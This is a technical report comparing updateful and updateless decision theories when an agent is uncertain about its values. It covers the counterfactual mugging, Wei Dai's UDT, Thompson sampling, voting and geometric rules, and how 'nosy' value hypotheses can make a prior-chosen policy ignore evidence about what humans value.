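# Updateful and updateless decision theories when values are uncertain

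## What is the difference between updating before acting and choosing a policy in advance?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the standard account, the agent has probabilities for the ways the world might be and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. Sometimes the agent is also unsure which values are correct, and therefore which utility function to use, though it may come across evidence about them.

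An agent that is uncertain about its values can update its probabilities each time it learns something and act on the updated ones. Or, before it learns anything, it can choose a policy that says what to do in response to each thing it might learn, and then follow that policy. Both methods lead to the same action in most everyday choices. When they differ, the choice of method can determine whether evidence about values affects what the agent does.

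### The two methods in an ordinary case

Suppose an executor must spend a bequest on either a library or a park. The donor wanted one of the two, but the executor does not know which, and there is a letter in the donor's desk. Before opening the desk, the executor assigns each building a probability of one half. These are the *prior* probabilities. A donor who wanted a library would have left a letter about books with probability 0.8 and a letter about trees with probability 0.2. For a donor who wanted a park, these probabilities are reversed. The executor finds the letter about books, multiplies each prior probability by the probability that a donor who wanted that building would have left this letter, and rescales the results to sum to one. The probability that the donor wanted a library is now 0.8, and the probability that the donor wanted a park is 0.2. These are the *posterior* probabilities,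 and calculating them this way is called updating, or conditioning.

The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the building the donor wanted has a utility of 100 and the other has a utility of 0, then after the letter about books, the library has an expected utility of 80 and the park has an expected utility of 20.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every observation the agent might make. With two possible letters and two possible buildings, the executor has four policies without lotteries. Under the prior, following the letter is worth 80, always building the library and always building the park are worth 50 each, and defying the letter is worth 20.

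Write *o* for an observation, *a* for an action, *w* for a complete way the world might be and *U*(*w*) for its utility. *Updateful* choice takes each action by the probabilities the agent holds after conditioning on what it has observed:

$$a^*(o)=\arg\max_a \sum_w P(w\mid o,a)\,U(w)$$

("Arg max" means the option for which the quantity that follows is largest.) *Updateless* choice ranks whole policies by the prior, and the agent then follows the best of them whatever it observes:

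$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi \sum_w P(w\mid \pi)\,U(w)$$

The second formula does not contain the observation *o*. The agent uses *o* only after choosing a policy, to look up the action the policy specifies and take it. So an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. The executor's best policy is to follow the letter, so an updateless executor who finds the letter about books builds the library, as an updateful one does.

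There is a general reason for the agreement. Suppose the policy has no effect on which observations are likely, and what happens after an observation depends only on the action taken there. Then the prior expected utility of a policy splits into one term per observation:

$$\sum_w P(w\mid\pi)\,U(w)=\sum_o P(o)\,E[U\mid o,\pi(o)]$$

Each term contains a single action, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation separately, as the updateful agent already does. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) calls updating and then maximizing "naive decision theory" and identifies telepathic robots as one source of its failure. These are parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's strategy for a situation, whether or not that situation ever occurs. If the world contains one, a term can also depend on the agent's actions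 for other observations, so the agent can no longer choose each action separately.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov gave the best-known example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices reliably and never lies, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

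| What the agent does on tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected gain by the prior | Expected gain after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateful agent conditions on tails. Heads now has probability zero, so the $10,000 no longer counts, and the agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. An updateless agent compares the two policies using its prior probabilities. Paying is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, so it pays. The actions for heads and tails can't be evaluated separately here because the payoff on heads depends on what the policy does on tails.

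Nesov's game excludes two reasons an agent might have to pay even after updating. An agent that knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would make paying on tails in its interest. Nesov's agent had no chance to do this. The deal also happens only once, so the agent can't expect to earn the money back in later rounds.

Whether the agent *should* pay is disputed. The argument against paying is that the coin has already landed, and handing over $100 benefits no one in the actual world. The argument for paying is that an agent able to rewrite its own decision procedure before the flip would make itself one that pays, so the updateful agent uses a method it would have chosen to discard. Decision theorists say such an agent lacks reflective consistency. This property is a large part of the appeal of updateless choice. I think the argument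 for paying shows which disposition is more profitable to have, but someone who cares only about the tails world can accept that and still keep the $100.

The result of this calculation depends on the agent's prior over which beings it might meet, as well as on the coin. A commenter on Nesov's post added a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability that the agent meets No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability that it meets Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 0.33. After meeting Omega, an updateful agent ignores No-mega, while an updateless agent still gives No-mega its original weight.

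### Where updateless decision theory came from

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He described an algorithm whose input contains all of its memories and sense data. The algorithm has a list of programs, each of which might be the universe it inhabits, and a utility function over the ways those programs might run. For each output it could return on its actual input, it estimates how the programs would run if it returned that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai did not specify how the "mathematical intuition" that makes these estimates would work, and he listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

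The algorithm never sets a program's probability to zero and rescales the rest. It can ignore programs that its output does not affect, since they add the same amount to every option. In a reply to a reader of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) wrote that the weights of the mugging's two universes have been "unchanging" since the beginning of time. In Dai's treatment of the mugging, which swaps the sides of the coin, the agent pays if paying makes a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With these sums, an increase of one percentage point breaks even, because 1% of $10,000 is $100.

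Dai also showed that the algorithm can reproduce ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability of red, and its accuracy is scored logarithmically. The best function from past draws to predictions gives the share of red among the remaining balls. That share is one half at first, then four ninths if the first ball was red. An agent that picks this function in advance makes the same predictions as one that updates after every draw.

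The 2009 version had a flaw, which Dai repaired in February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. His counterexample was a coordination game in which two identical agents with the same preferences receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and do well only if one outputs A and the other outputs B. On input 1, the original algorithm compares A with B, but which is better depends on what the other agent outputs on input 2. That agent's choice depends on the first agent's in the same way, so comparing single outputs doesn't determine which agent should output A and which should output B.

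Version 1.1 compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs. Two of the four mappings succeed ("A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse), both agents pick the same one by the same procedure, and each looks up its own entry. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions. If *M* is the probability that mathematical intuition assigns to a set of execution histories *E*, version 1 chooses an output *Y* for the input *X* it has received:

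$$Y^*=\arg\max_Y \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Version 1.1 chooses a mapping *f* before it considers any input, and then returns the value of that mapping at *X*:

$$f^*=\arg\max_f \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

A mapping of this kind is called a policy, and "UDT" from here on means version 1.1. Running UDT as a procedure would take far too much computation, since two actions and twenty possible observations already give more than a million policies to compare. This report uses it to define what an ideal updateless agent would choose.

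### Uncertain values as a fact about the world

None of this yet covers an agent that is unsure of its utility function, because both formulas take *U* as given. Abram Demski supplied a way to bring such an agent in, in *Geometric UDT* (2025). Treat the question of which values are correct as a question of fact, with an answer in every possible world. A *value hypothesis* is then a claim about which utility function is the correct one, and it has a prior probability like any other claim. Demski's example is a machine that must learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows. In worlds where the puppy hypothesis is true, the machine's overall utility function scores the world by its puppies; in the others, by its rainbows. In general, with hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, and a utility function *U*ᵢ for each,

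$$U(w)=U_i(w)\quad\text{whenever } H_i \text{ is true in } w$$

The agent now has a single utility function and ordinary uncertainty about the world, so both methods of choice apply without change. As long as the policy has no effect on which hypothesis is true, its prior expected utility is

$$\sum_i P(H_i)\,V_i(\pi),\qquad V_i(\pi)=E[U_i\mid H_i,\pi]$$

where *V*ᵢ is the expected utility of the policy if hypothesis *i* is true, measured by that hypothesis's own utility function. The executor was already a case of this, with the donor's wish as the fact and the letter as evidence about it.

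The device requires someone to put the rival utility functions on a common scale, since multiplying one of them by ten gives it ten times the weight in the sum. No observation of puppies or rainbows can determine that scale. The device also leaves open which worlds each *U*ᵢ covers. A *local* hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in worlds where it is true, whereas a *nosy* one also assigns value to what the agent does in worlds where another hypothesis is true.

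Two updateful policies will come up repeatedly. An agent following *updateful EDT* applies evidential decision theory after updating, so it takes the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence and the action, as in the first formula above. Causal decision theory, by contrast, takes the dependence of probabilities on the chosen option to be causal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. An agent using *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best according to that hypothesis. After the letter about books, an executor who follows updateful EDT builds the library for certain, while one who uses Thompson sampling builds it with probability 0.8 and the park with probability 0.2.

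### Gains, losses and influence

A *Pareto improvement* is a change of policy that raises *V*ᵢ for at least one hypothesis and lowers it for none. This is a stricter standard than prior expected utility. If heads and tails in the mugging stood for two value hypotheses, switching from refusing to paying would raise prior expected utility, but it would not be a Pareto improvement, because it would lower *V*ᵢ for tails by $100. An agent that refuses can at least argue that it avoids this loss, but it would have no such defence if its policy were worse under every hypothesis.

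Demski objects to policies that risk "completely ignoring" the correct hypothesis. To make this phrase precise, we can test a hypothesis's influence by removing it from the prior, rescaling the others, and letting the agent choose again by the same method. If the agent's action after a particular observation doesn't change, the hypothesis was *unrepresented after that observation*. If this is true for every observation, it was *unrepresented overall*.

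Under updateful EDT, the park hypothesis is unrepresented after the letter about books, since the executor would build the library even if that hypothesis were removed. It is still represented overall, because the executor would build the park after the letter about trees. An unrepresented hypothesis can also do well. For example, a third hypothesis might be that the donor would have liked any building with a roof. Removing it after the letter about books wouldn't change the executor's choice, but the library is very good by its standards. The worrying cases are those in which a hypothesis has no influence and the agent's choice is bad by its standards.

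Updateful EDT can leave a hypothesis unrepresented after an observation that has not ruled it out. An updateless policy can leave a hypothesis unrepresented overall, so that even overwhelming evidence for it does not change what the agent does. The problem is to find out when each happens, and whether an agent can avoid the second without making choices that are worse under every hypothesis.

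## How do updating policies share control among value hypotheses?

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski writes that a hypothesis gets "more control" as it becomes more probable, whether the agent follows updateful EDT or uses Thompson sampling. This is true in the sense that raising the posterior probability of one hypothesis, and scaling down the others, never makes the agent's choice worse by that hypothesis's standards. But while a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 30% determines the action 30% of the time under Thompson sampling, it might determine the action every time or never under updateful EDT, depending on how much is at stake under each hypothesis.

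### The two allocation rules

Write *p*ᵢ for the posterior probability of hypothesis *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*) for the expected utility of action *a* if that hypothesis is true, measured by its own utility function. Assume that taking an action is not itself evidence about which hypothesis is true. Updateful EDT weights each expected utility by the posterior and takes the action with the highest total:

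$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_i p_i\,u_i(a)$$

Thompson sampling starts from the best action under each hypothesis, *m*ᵢ. The probability *q*(*a*) of taking an action is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which that action is best:

$$m_i=\arg\max_a u_i(a),\qquad q(a)=\sum_{i:\,m_i=a}p_i$$

Thompson sampling is also called "probability matching" because, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains, it takes each action with the probability that the action is the best one. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) distinguishes it from expected-utility maximization by the order of two operations. An expected-utility maximizer averages over the hypotheses and then picks an action. A Thompson sampler draws one hypothesis and then picks an action as if that hypothesis were certainly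 true, so it ignores what happens if the draw is wrong.

Suppose hypotheses A and B have posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, and there are two actions, one best under each. An agent *serves* a hypothesis when it takes the action that is best under it. The stakes are equal, since each hypothesis assigns a utility of 1 to its best action and 0 to the other. Serving A has an expected utility of 0.6 and serving B has 0.4, so updateful EDT always serves A. Thompson sampling serves A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is less than the 0.6 from always serving A.

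Now suppose the posteriors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the stakes are 1 under A and 20 under B. Serving A is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and serving B is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, so updateful EDT always serves B, although A is nine times as probable. Thompson sampling still serves A with probability 0.9. With these stakes, updateful EDT serves only B when B's posterior is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, and only A when it is below.

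An expected-utility maximizer has no reason to soften this jump with a lottery. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains that a lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions in it, so one of those actions always does at least as well.

The second case depends heavily on the number 20, which someone had to choose when putting the two utility functions on a common scale. Thompson sampling does not depend on that number, because multiplying a utility function by ten or adding a constant to it does not change which action is best. This is an advantage if there is no principled way to compare utilities across the hypotheses. If the comparison is meaningful, it is a serious drawback, because a Thompson sampler treats a trivial preference and an urgent need the same when they are equally probable.

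Updateful EDT chooses a compromise between hypotheses when the compromise has the highest expected utility. In the earlier example, the posteriors are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with equal stakes. If we add a third action worth 0.7 under either hypothesis, its expected utility is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for serving A fully, so updateful EDT takes it. B has some influence here despite being less probable, because without B the agent would serve A fully. If the compromise were worth only 0.55, updateful EDT would reject it and B would again be unrepresented. Thompson sampling would take neither compromise, because neither is the best action under any hypothesis.

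### A noisy signal about an improbable hypothesis

Updating on evidence for a hypothesis does not always increase its influence. For example, an agent might be uncertain between two local hypotheses, a majority hypothesis with a prior of 0.95 and a minority hypothesis with a prior of 0.05. The agent receives a signal that names one of them and is right 90% of the time, whichever is true. Each hypothesis scores 1 if the agent serves it and 0 otherwise, and there is no compromise action.

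| Signal names | Chance of this signal | Posterior of majority | Posterior of minority | Updateful EDT serves | Thompson sampling serves the minority with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.86 | 0.994 | 0.006 | Majority | 0.006 |
| Minority | 0.14 | 0.679 | 0.321 | Majority | 0.321 |

A signal favouring the minority hypothesis multiplies its odds by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19. This raises its probability from 0.05 to only 0.32, so updateful EDT serves the majority hypothesis whichever signal it receives. The agent's expected utility is 1 if the majority hypothesis is true and 0 if the minority hypothesis is true. The minority hypothesis therefore never gets control, even though the agent updates correctly and the evidence sometimes favours it.

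Thompson sampling responds to the signal. If the minority hypothesis is true, the signal names it 90% of the time, and its expected utility is

$$0.9\times 0.321+0.1\times 0.006\approx 0.290$$

The corresponding figure for the majority is 0.9 × 0.994 + 0.1 × 0.679 ≈ 0.963. Compared with updateful EDT, the majority loses about 0.037 and the minority gains 0.290. Weighted by the prior, though, this is a small loss, from 0.95 to about 0.929, which an agent that cares only about expected utility would not accept.

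The minority's 0.290 is also an average over draws. If the agent makes a single irreversible choice, there is about a 71% chance that the minority hypothesis gets nothing, even if it is true. In general, Thompson sampling leaves a hypothesis with a positive posterior unrepresented only if all the others have the same best action. This guarantees the hypothesis a chance, possibly a very small one, of determining the action.

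More evidence can end the minority's exclusion under updateful EDT. Two independent signals for the minority raise its odds to 81:19, a probability of 0.81, and the agent then serves it. A single signal would be enough if it were right more than 95% of the time, or if serving the minority were worth more than 19/9 (about 2.1) times as much as serving the majority. Whether the minority has any influence can therefore depend on a factor of two in the choice of scale.

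### What happens after conclusive evidence

Both rules exclude a hypothesis once its posterior reaches zero. If the signal in the example were always right, both rules would serve whichever hypothesis it indicated, and each hypothesis would have an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. Since the hypotheses are local, neither loses utility by having no control in worlds where the other is true.

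A hypothesis can lose value under an updating policy if it is nosy, meaning that it assigns value to what happens in worlds where a different hypothesis is true. In Demski's example of puppies and rainbows, the puppy hypothesis is nosy if it also assigns value to puppies the machine would make in a world where humans value rainbows. That world doesn't have to exist. Demski suggests that someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and the puppy hypothesis could then assign value to the simulated puppies.

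If the machine finds conclusive evidence that humans value rainbows, the puppy hypothesis has a posterior of zero, and the machine makes only rainbows. Its policy of making rainbows here also determines what a simulation in puppy-world would contain, which affects how good puppy-world is by the puppy hypothesis's standards. The machine ignores this effect because updating has removed puppy-world from its calculation, just as updating removes the heads outcome in the counterfactual mugging.

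If each hypothesis assigns a value of 1 to being served in its own world and another 1 to being served in the other world, then with conclusive evidence each gets 1 out of a possible 2 under either updateful rule. Thompson sampling's proportional shares make no difference, because only one hypothesis is left to draw. The noisy signal left the minority hypothesis with some probability, though too little to win under updateful EDT. Conclusive evidence leaves the ruled-out hypothesis with no probability in the worlds where the agent acts, and further evidence of the same kind cannot restore its influence.

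### Voting and geometric maximization

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (Scott Garrabrant, 2022) compares expected-utility maximization with voting by probability and with Thompson sampling, for an agent that knows its goal but is uncertain about its environment. The formulas require only a utility for each action under each hypothesis, so they also apply to uncertainty about values. In each formula, the agent chooses a lottery *q* over actions.

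Voting by probability gives each hypothesis's best action a weight equal to the hypothesis's posterior probability, and the agent takes the action with the most total weight. Garrabrant shows that replacing the ordinary average over hypotheses in the same formula with a *geometric* average gives Thompson sampling. A geometric average raises each quantity to the power of its probability and multiplies the results.

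To see why this produces proportional shares, take the posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4 again. Voting maximizes 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of serving A, so *q* = 1. The geometric version maximizes

$$q^{0.6}(1-q)^{0.4}$$

This product is zero at *q* = 1 because the second factor is zero. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.6. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* derives the general result that the product is largest when each action's probability equals its voting weight.

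A fourth rule applies the geometric average directly to the expected utilities, without replacing each utility function with a vote for one action. In a reply to a comment on his post, Garrabrant describes this as something like Nash bargaining, a method for dividing the gains from cooperation between parties. All four rules give different results in the following case. The posteriors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the stakes are 1 and 20, and a compromise action achieves 60% of what is at stake under each hypothesis. The quantity *E*[*u*ᵢ] is the expected utility of the lottery under hypothesis *i*.

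| Rule | Quantity it maximizes | What the agent does | Expected utility if A is true | Expected utility if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $\sum_i p_i E[u_i]$ | Serves B | 0 | 20 |
| Voting by probability | $\sum_i p_i q(m_i)$ | Serves A | 1 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | $\prod_i q(m_i)^{p_i}$ | Serves A with probability 0.9, B with 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Geometric maximization | $\prod_i E[u_i]^{p_i}$ | Serves A with probability 0.75, compromises with 0.25 | 0.9 | 3 |

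Garrabrant thinks the main benefit of voting is that it resists *Pascal's mugging*, in which a very improbable promise of enormous utility takes over an agent's decisions. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, but under it one action is worth ten million. The hypothesis adds 10 to that action's expected utility, enough to outweigh an almost certain hypothesis with a stake of 1. Under voting, it gets only one millionth of the votes, however much utility is at stake. Thompson sampling limits its influence in the same way, since the agent would take the action on its account in only one of every million draws, on average.

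The same feature makes voting unresponsive to stakes that really are large. In the table, B receives nothing although twenty times as much depends on it. Voting is also sensitive to how we divide the possibilities into hypotheses. Suppose A has a probability of 0.4 and two versions of B, with slightly different best actions, have 0.3 each. A wins the vote, but if we merge the two versions into one hypothesis with a single best action, B wins with 0.6. Under Thompson sampling, A keeps a share of 0.4 either way.

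In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Garrabrant illustrates this with a bet. He has $100, can bet at even odds, and believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. To maximize expected money, he should bet everything on heads, which leaves him with nothing if the coin lands tails. Alternatively, he can treat the version of himself who will see heads as the owner of $60 and the version who will see tails as the owner of $40. Each version bets its share on the outcome it will see, for a net bet of $20 on heads. He then ends with $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails.

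His friend Kelly also has $100 and thinks tails has a 90% chance, so by the same method she bets a net $80 on tails. A third person, Marge, has $200 and thinks Garrabrant and Kelly are equally likely to be right. Betting proportionally, she puts a net $60 on tails, which equals the other two's combined net bet. If all three put everything on the outcome they thought likelier, Marge would bet $200 on tails, while the other two's bets would cancel. Proportional control gives the same result here whether the two views belong to two agents or to one. The example also shows that an agent with a divisible resource can sometimes share control without a lottery.

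Thompson sampling can, however, depend on how hypotheses are grouped. A commenter on Garrabrant's post imagined a suitcase with a six-digit lock. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9. If each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, some guess is best under each of them and passing is best under none. An agent using Thompson sampling therefore always guesses, for an expected utility of about 1.00001, although passing is worth 9 under every hypothesis. Voting also leads to a guess. If the agent instead treats the combination as a random fact within a single hypothesis, it passes under both rules. Garrabrant replied that Thompson sampling contains two maximizations, one within each hypothesis and one over lotteries, and that the first need not happen at the same level as the geometric average.

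Geometric maximization of utilities avoids this problem, but its result depends on where each utility scale has its zero. In the table, the zero for each hypothesis is its worst outcome. If we added 10 to the utility of every outcome under B, B's ranking of the lotteries would stay the same, but the agent would serve A for certain. The rule would no longer protect against ignoring B, because leaving B unserved would no longer make the product zero. Garrabrant sees an advantage in Thompson sampling because it converts everything into probabilities, which have a "semi-principled" zero. Bargaining theory sets the zero by measuring gains from a baseline policy.

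### From drug trials to sequential decisions

Thompson sampling began as a way to learn while acting. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) defended the use of data, "however meagre, as a guide to action" when a decision cannot wait for more. His problem, as Ortega and Braun describe it, was to find the better of two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. If the first drug has a probability *P* of being better, a fraction *P* of the next patients should receive it, so that a run of bad luck can't permanently remove a good drug from the trial.

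According to Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, researchers largely ignored the method for decades, although several rediscovered it independently. Interest revived after two articles showed that it performed well in practice, and companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn adopted it for tasks such as choosing advertisements. It also remains part of the literature on medical trials, where Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, propose combining it with a precomputed table for deciding when to stop a trial.

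Russo and colleagues illustrate Thompson sampling with three actions that each either succeed or fail. The agent estimates success rates of 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, both from long experience, and 0.4 for the third, from very few trials. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will probably take the first forever. Thompson sampling takes the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third have the same estimate, but only the third has a real chance of being the best.

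Ortega and Braun extended the method from single choices like these to general sequential decisions. Their agent draws a hypothesis about its whole environment, acts on the best policy for that environment, then updates and draws again. They defend this as reasonable when the agent cannot compute the best overall policy, but describe a case in which it fails badly. There are two possible environments, and a reward requires *k* consecutive uses of action A in one and of action B in the other. The agent learns nothing until a reward arrives, so it keeps drawing each environment with probability one half. It needs about 2^*k* actions to succeed, or roughly a million if *k* is 20, while the best policy needs about *k*. Drawing once every *k* steps would solve the problem in this case.

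The strongest results in favour of Thompson sampling concern learning. Garrabrant considers a hypothesis that is almost true but wrongly predicts that a certain action will get the agent eaten by wolves. If this hypothesis has enough prior probability, an agent that maximizes expected utility or votes never takes the action, so it never finds out that there are no wolves. An agent that uses Thompson sampling occasionally tries the action. Under Garrabrant's assumptions, its probability of acting as the true hypothesis recommends converges to one. Taking random actions at a steadily falling rate doesn't guarantee this, because a hypothesis might predict wolves only on days whose number is a power of two.

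These results assume that the agent knows what it is trying to achieve and receives good feedback on it, which Garrabrant calls "a substantial philosophical assumption". An agent with uncertain values may lack that feedback. If the machine in Demski's example makes puppies, it will observe puppies, but that won't tell it whether humans value them unless the humans respond. Without a response, the lottery produces no information about values, and it has a lower expected utility than the action updateful EDT would take. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that matching one's predictions to known probabilities is "clearly a suboptimal strategy". The remaining argument for the lottery is the idea behind Garrabrant's bets, that each hypothesis should get a share of control in proportion to its probability. An agent that only maximizes expected utility has no reason to accept that idea.

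## When does a policy chosen from the prior follow the evidence about values, and when does it ignore it?

An updateless agent never removes a value hypothesis from its calculation, even after evidence refutes it. If every hypothesis is local, the agent still responds to evidence about values exactly as updateful EDT does. If some hypotheses are nosy, it responds less strongly, and sometimes not at all.

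### Why the two methods agree about local hypotheses

Write *u*ᵢ(*o*, *a*) for the expected utility of taking action *a* after observation *o* if hypothesis *i* is true, measured by that hypothesis's own utility function. The value of a policy under a local hypothesis is an average over the observations the agent might make in worlds where that hypothesis is true:

$$V_i(\pi)=\sum_o P(o\mid H_i)\,u_i(o,\pi(o))$$

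To get prior expected utility, we multiply each of these values by the prior probability of its hypothesis and add them up. The probability that hypothesis *i* is true and the agent observes *o* is *P*(*H*ᵢ)*P*(*o* | *H*ᵢ), which equals *P*(*o*)*P*(*H*ᵢ | *o*). Grouping the terms by observation then gives

$$\sum_i P(H_i)\,V_i(\pi)=\sum_o P(o)\sum_i P(H_i\mid o)\,u_i(o,\pi(o))$$

The inner sum weights each hypothesis by its posterior and is the quantity that updateful EDT maximizes after observing *o*. Each action appears in only one term, so the two methods can differ only when actions tie or when the observation had a prior probability of zero. After a zero-probability observation, no action affects the total, so an updateless policy may specify any action.

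This derivation needs the same assumptions as the executor's case, and those assumptions fail if the world contains a telepathic robot that reacts to the agent's strategy. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state a similar result for an agent that makes a series of observations and choices. They model its situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent's actions affect a hidden state and the agent receives signals about that state. A policy is optimal in a POMDP if and only if each action is the best one given the history so far and what the policy will do later. It doesn't matter what the policy would do after some other history. This is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, and it holds for any utility function over the sequence of states.

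A POMDP cannot represent a telepathic robot, because the POMDP's state depends only on the actions the agent actually takes. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) warns that POMDPs are "highly inappropriate" for a machine that might be copied or simulated, and knows of no equivalent of Bellman's principle for that case.

The two methods treat local hypotheses the same way, so they also neglect the same ones. In the example with the majority, the minority and the noisy signal, always serving the majority is worth 0.95 under the prior, following the signal 0.90, defying it 0.10, and always serving the minority 0.05. An updateless agent therefore serves the majority whatever the signal, as does an agent using updateful EDT. Either agent would follow a signal that was always right.

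An updateless agent can respond to the result of a calculation in the same way. In a 2024 essay, Demski imagined an AI that gives equal weight to two candidate priors, one of which would lead to catastrophe, and argued that the AI should update on which one is right. A reader could not see what updating would add, and replied with an example. One envelope contains $100, opening another costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless agent that wants money will run the computation if it has time, and open the envelope it indicates. If it has no time, it will open neither, because the expected value of choosing at random is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950.

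### Puppies and rainbows

Demski conceded the point for local hypotheses, then described a case where it fails. *Geometric UDT* repeats both the concession and the case. In this case, a machine gives the rainbow hypothesis and the puppy hypothesis a prior probability of one half each. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true. Filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true, because puppies are harder to make. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine can tell which world it is in.

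| Policy | Prior expected utility if both hypotheses are local | Prior expected utility if both value the other world as much as their own |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 95 |
| Make rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world | 95 | 95 |

With local hypotheses, the best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to value. This policy gets 100 in half of the cases and 90 in the other half, for an average of 95. A machine that always makes rainbows averages 50, because it gets 100 in half of the cases and nothing in the rest.

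In the nosy version, a policy's value under each hypothesis includes what the machine makes in both worlds. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, rainbows in rainbow-world are worth 100, and the rainbows the machine would have made in puppy-world are worth another 100. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 0 under the puppy hypothesis, which averages 100. Making what humans value in each world is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis, which still averages 95. The updateless machine therefore always makes rainbows, even when it can see that humans value puppies.

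The evidence has no effect on what the machine makes in puppy-world because an updateless agent doesn't replace the prior with the posterior. Puppies there are worth 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true, rainbows there are worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true, and each hypothesis has a prior of one half. None of these numbers change when the machine discovers that it is in puppy-world. The puppy hypothesis is unrepresented overall, since the machine would also make only rainbows if we removed it. Whether this is a mistake is disputed.

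A nosy rainbow hypothesis assigns value to rainbows even in a world where humans don't value them, and it assigns no value to puppies in any world. Nosiness is therefore different from indifference between puppies and rainbows, though the two are easy to confuse.

### How much nosiness it takes

The two versions are the ends of a scale. Let *k* be the weight each hypothesis gives to the other world, with its own world weighted 1. The hypotheses are local if *k* is 0 and fully nosy (the right-hand column of the table) if *k* is 1.

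In puppy-world, making puppies adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to prior expected utility, and making rainbows adds 0.5 × *k* × 100 = 50*k*, so the machine makes rainbows there if *k* exceeds 0.9. In rainbow-world, making rainbows adds 50 and making puppies adds 45*k*, so the machine makes rainbows for any *k* up to 1.

The threshold is as high as 0.9 only because the stakes are nearly equal. When they are less equal, the problem arises at much lower values of *k*. If puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, making puppies in puppy-world would add only 5 to the expected score, and making rainbows there would score higher once *k* exceeded 0.1. At *k* = 0.2, always making rainbows scores 60, while matching each world scores 55.

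For the general condition, suppose that conclusive evidence shows hypothesis B to be true. Write *S* for what is at stake under each hypothesis, and *k*_A for the weight that its rival A gives to B's world. If there is no compromise action, an updateless agent serves A anyway when

$$P(A)\,k_A\,S_A>P(B)\,S_B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k_A>\frac{P(B)\,S_B}{P(A)\,S_A}$$

The weight that B gives to A's world does not appear. A hypothesis that gives weight only to its own world can lose all its influence because its rival gives weight to that world too.

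A policy chosen from the prior is especially prone to ignoring an improbable hypothesis about values. Suppose two hypotheses have priors of 0.95 and 0.05, the stakes are equal, and the signal is always right. If both hypotheses are local, the policy follows the less probable one in every world where it is true. But if the more probable hypothesis gives those worlds more than 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the weight it gives its own, the policy ignores the less probable one everywhere.

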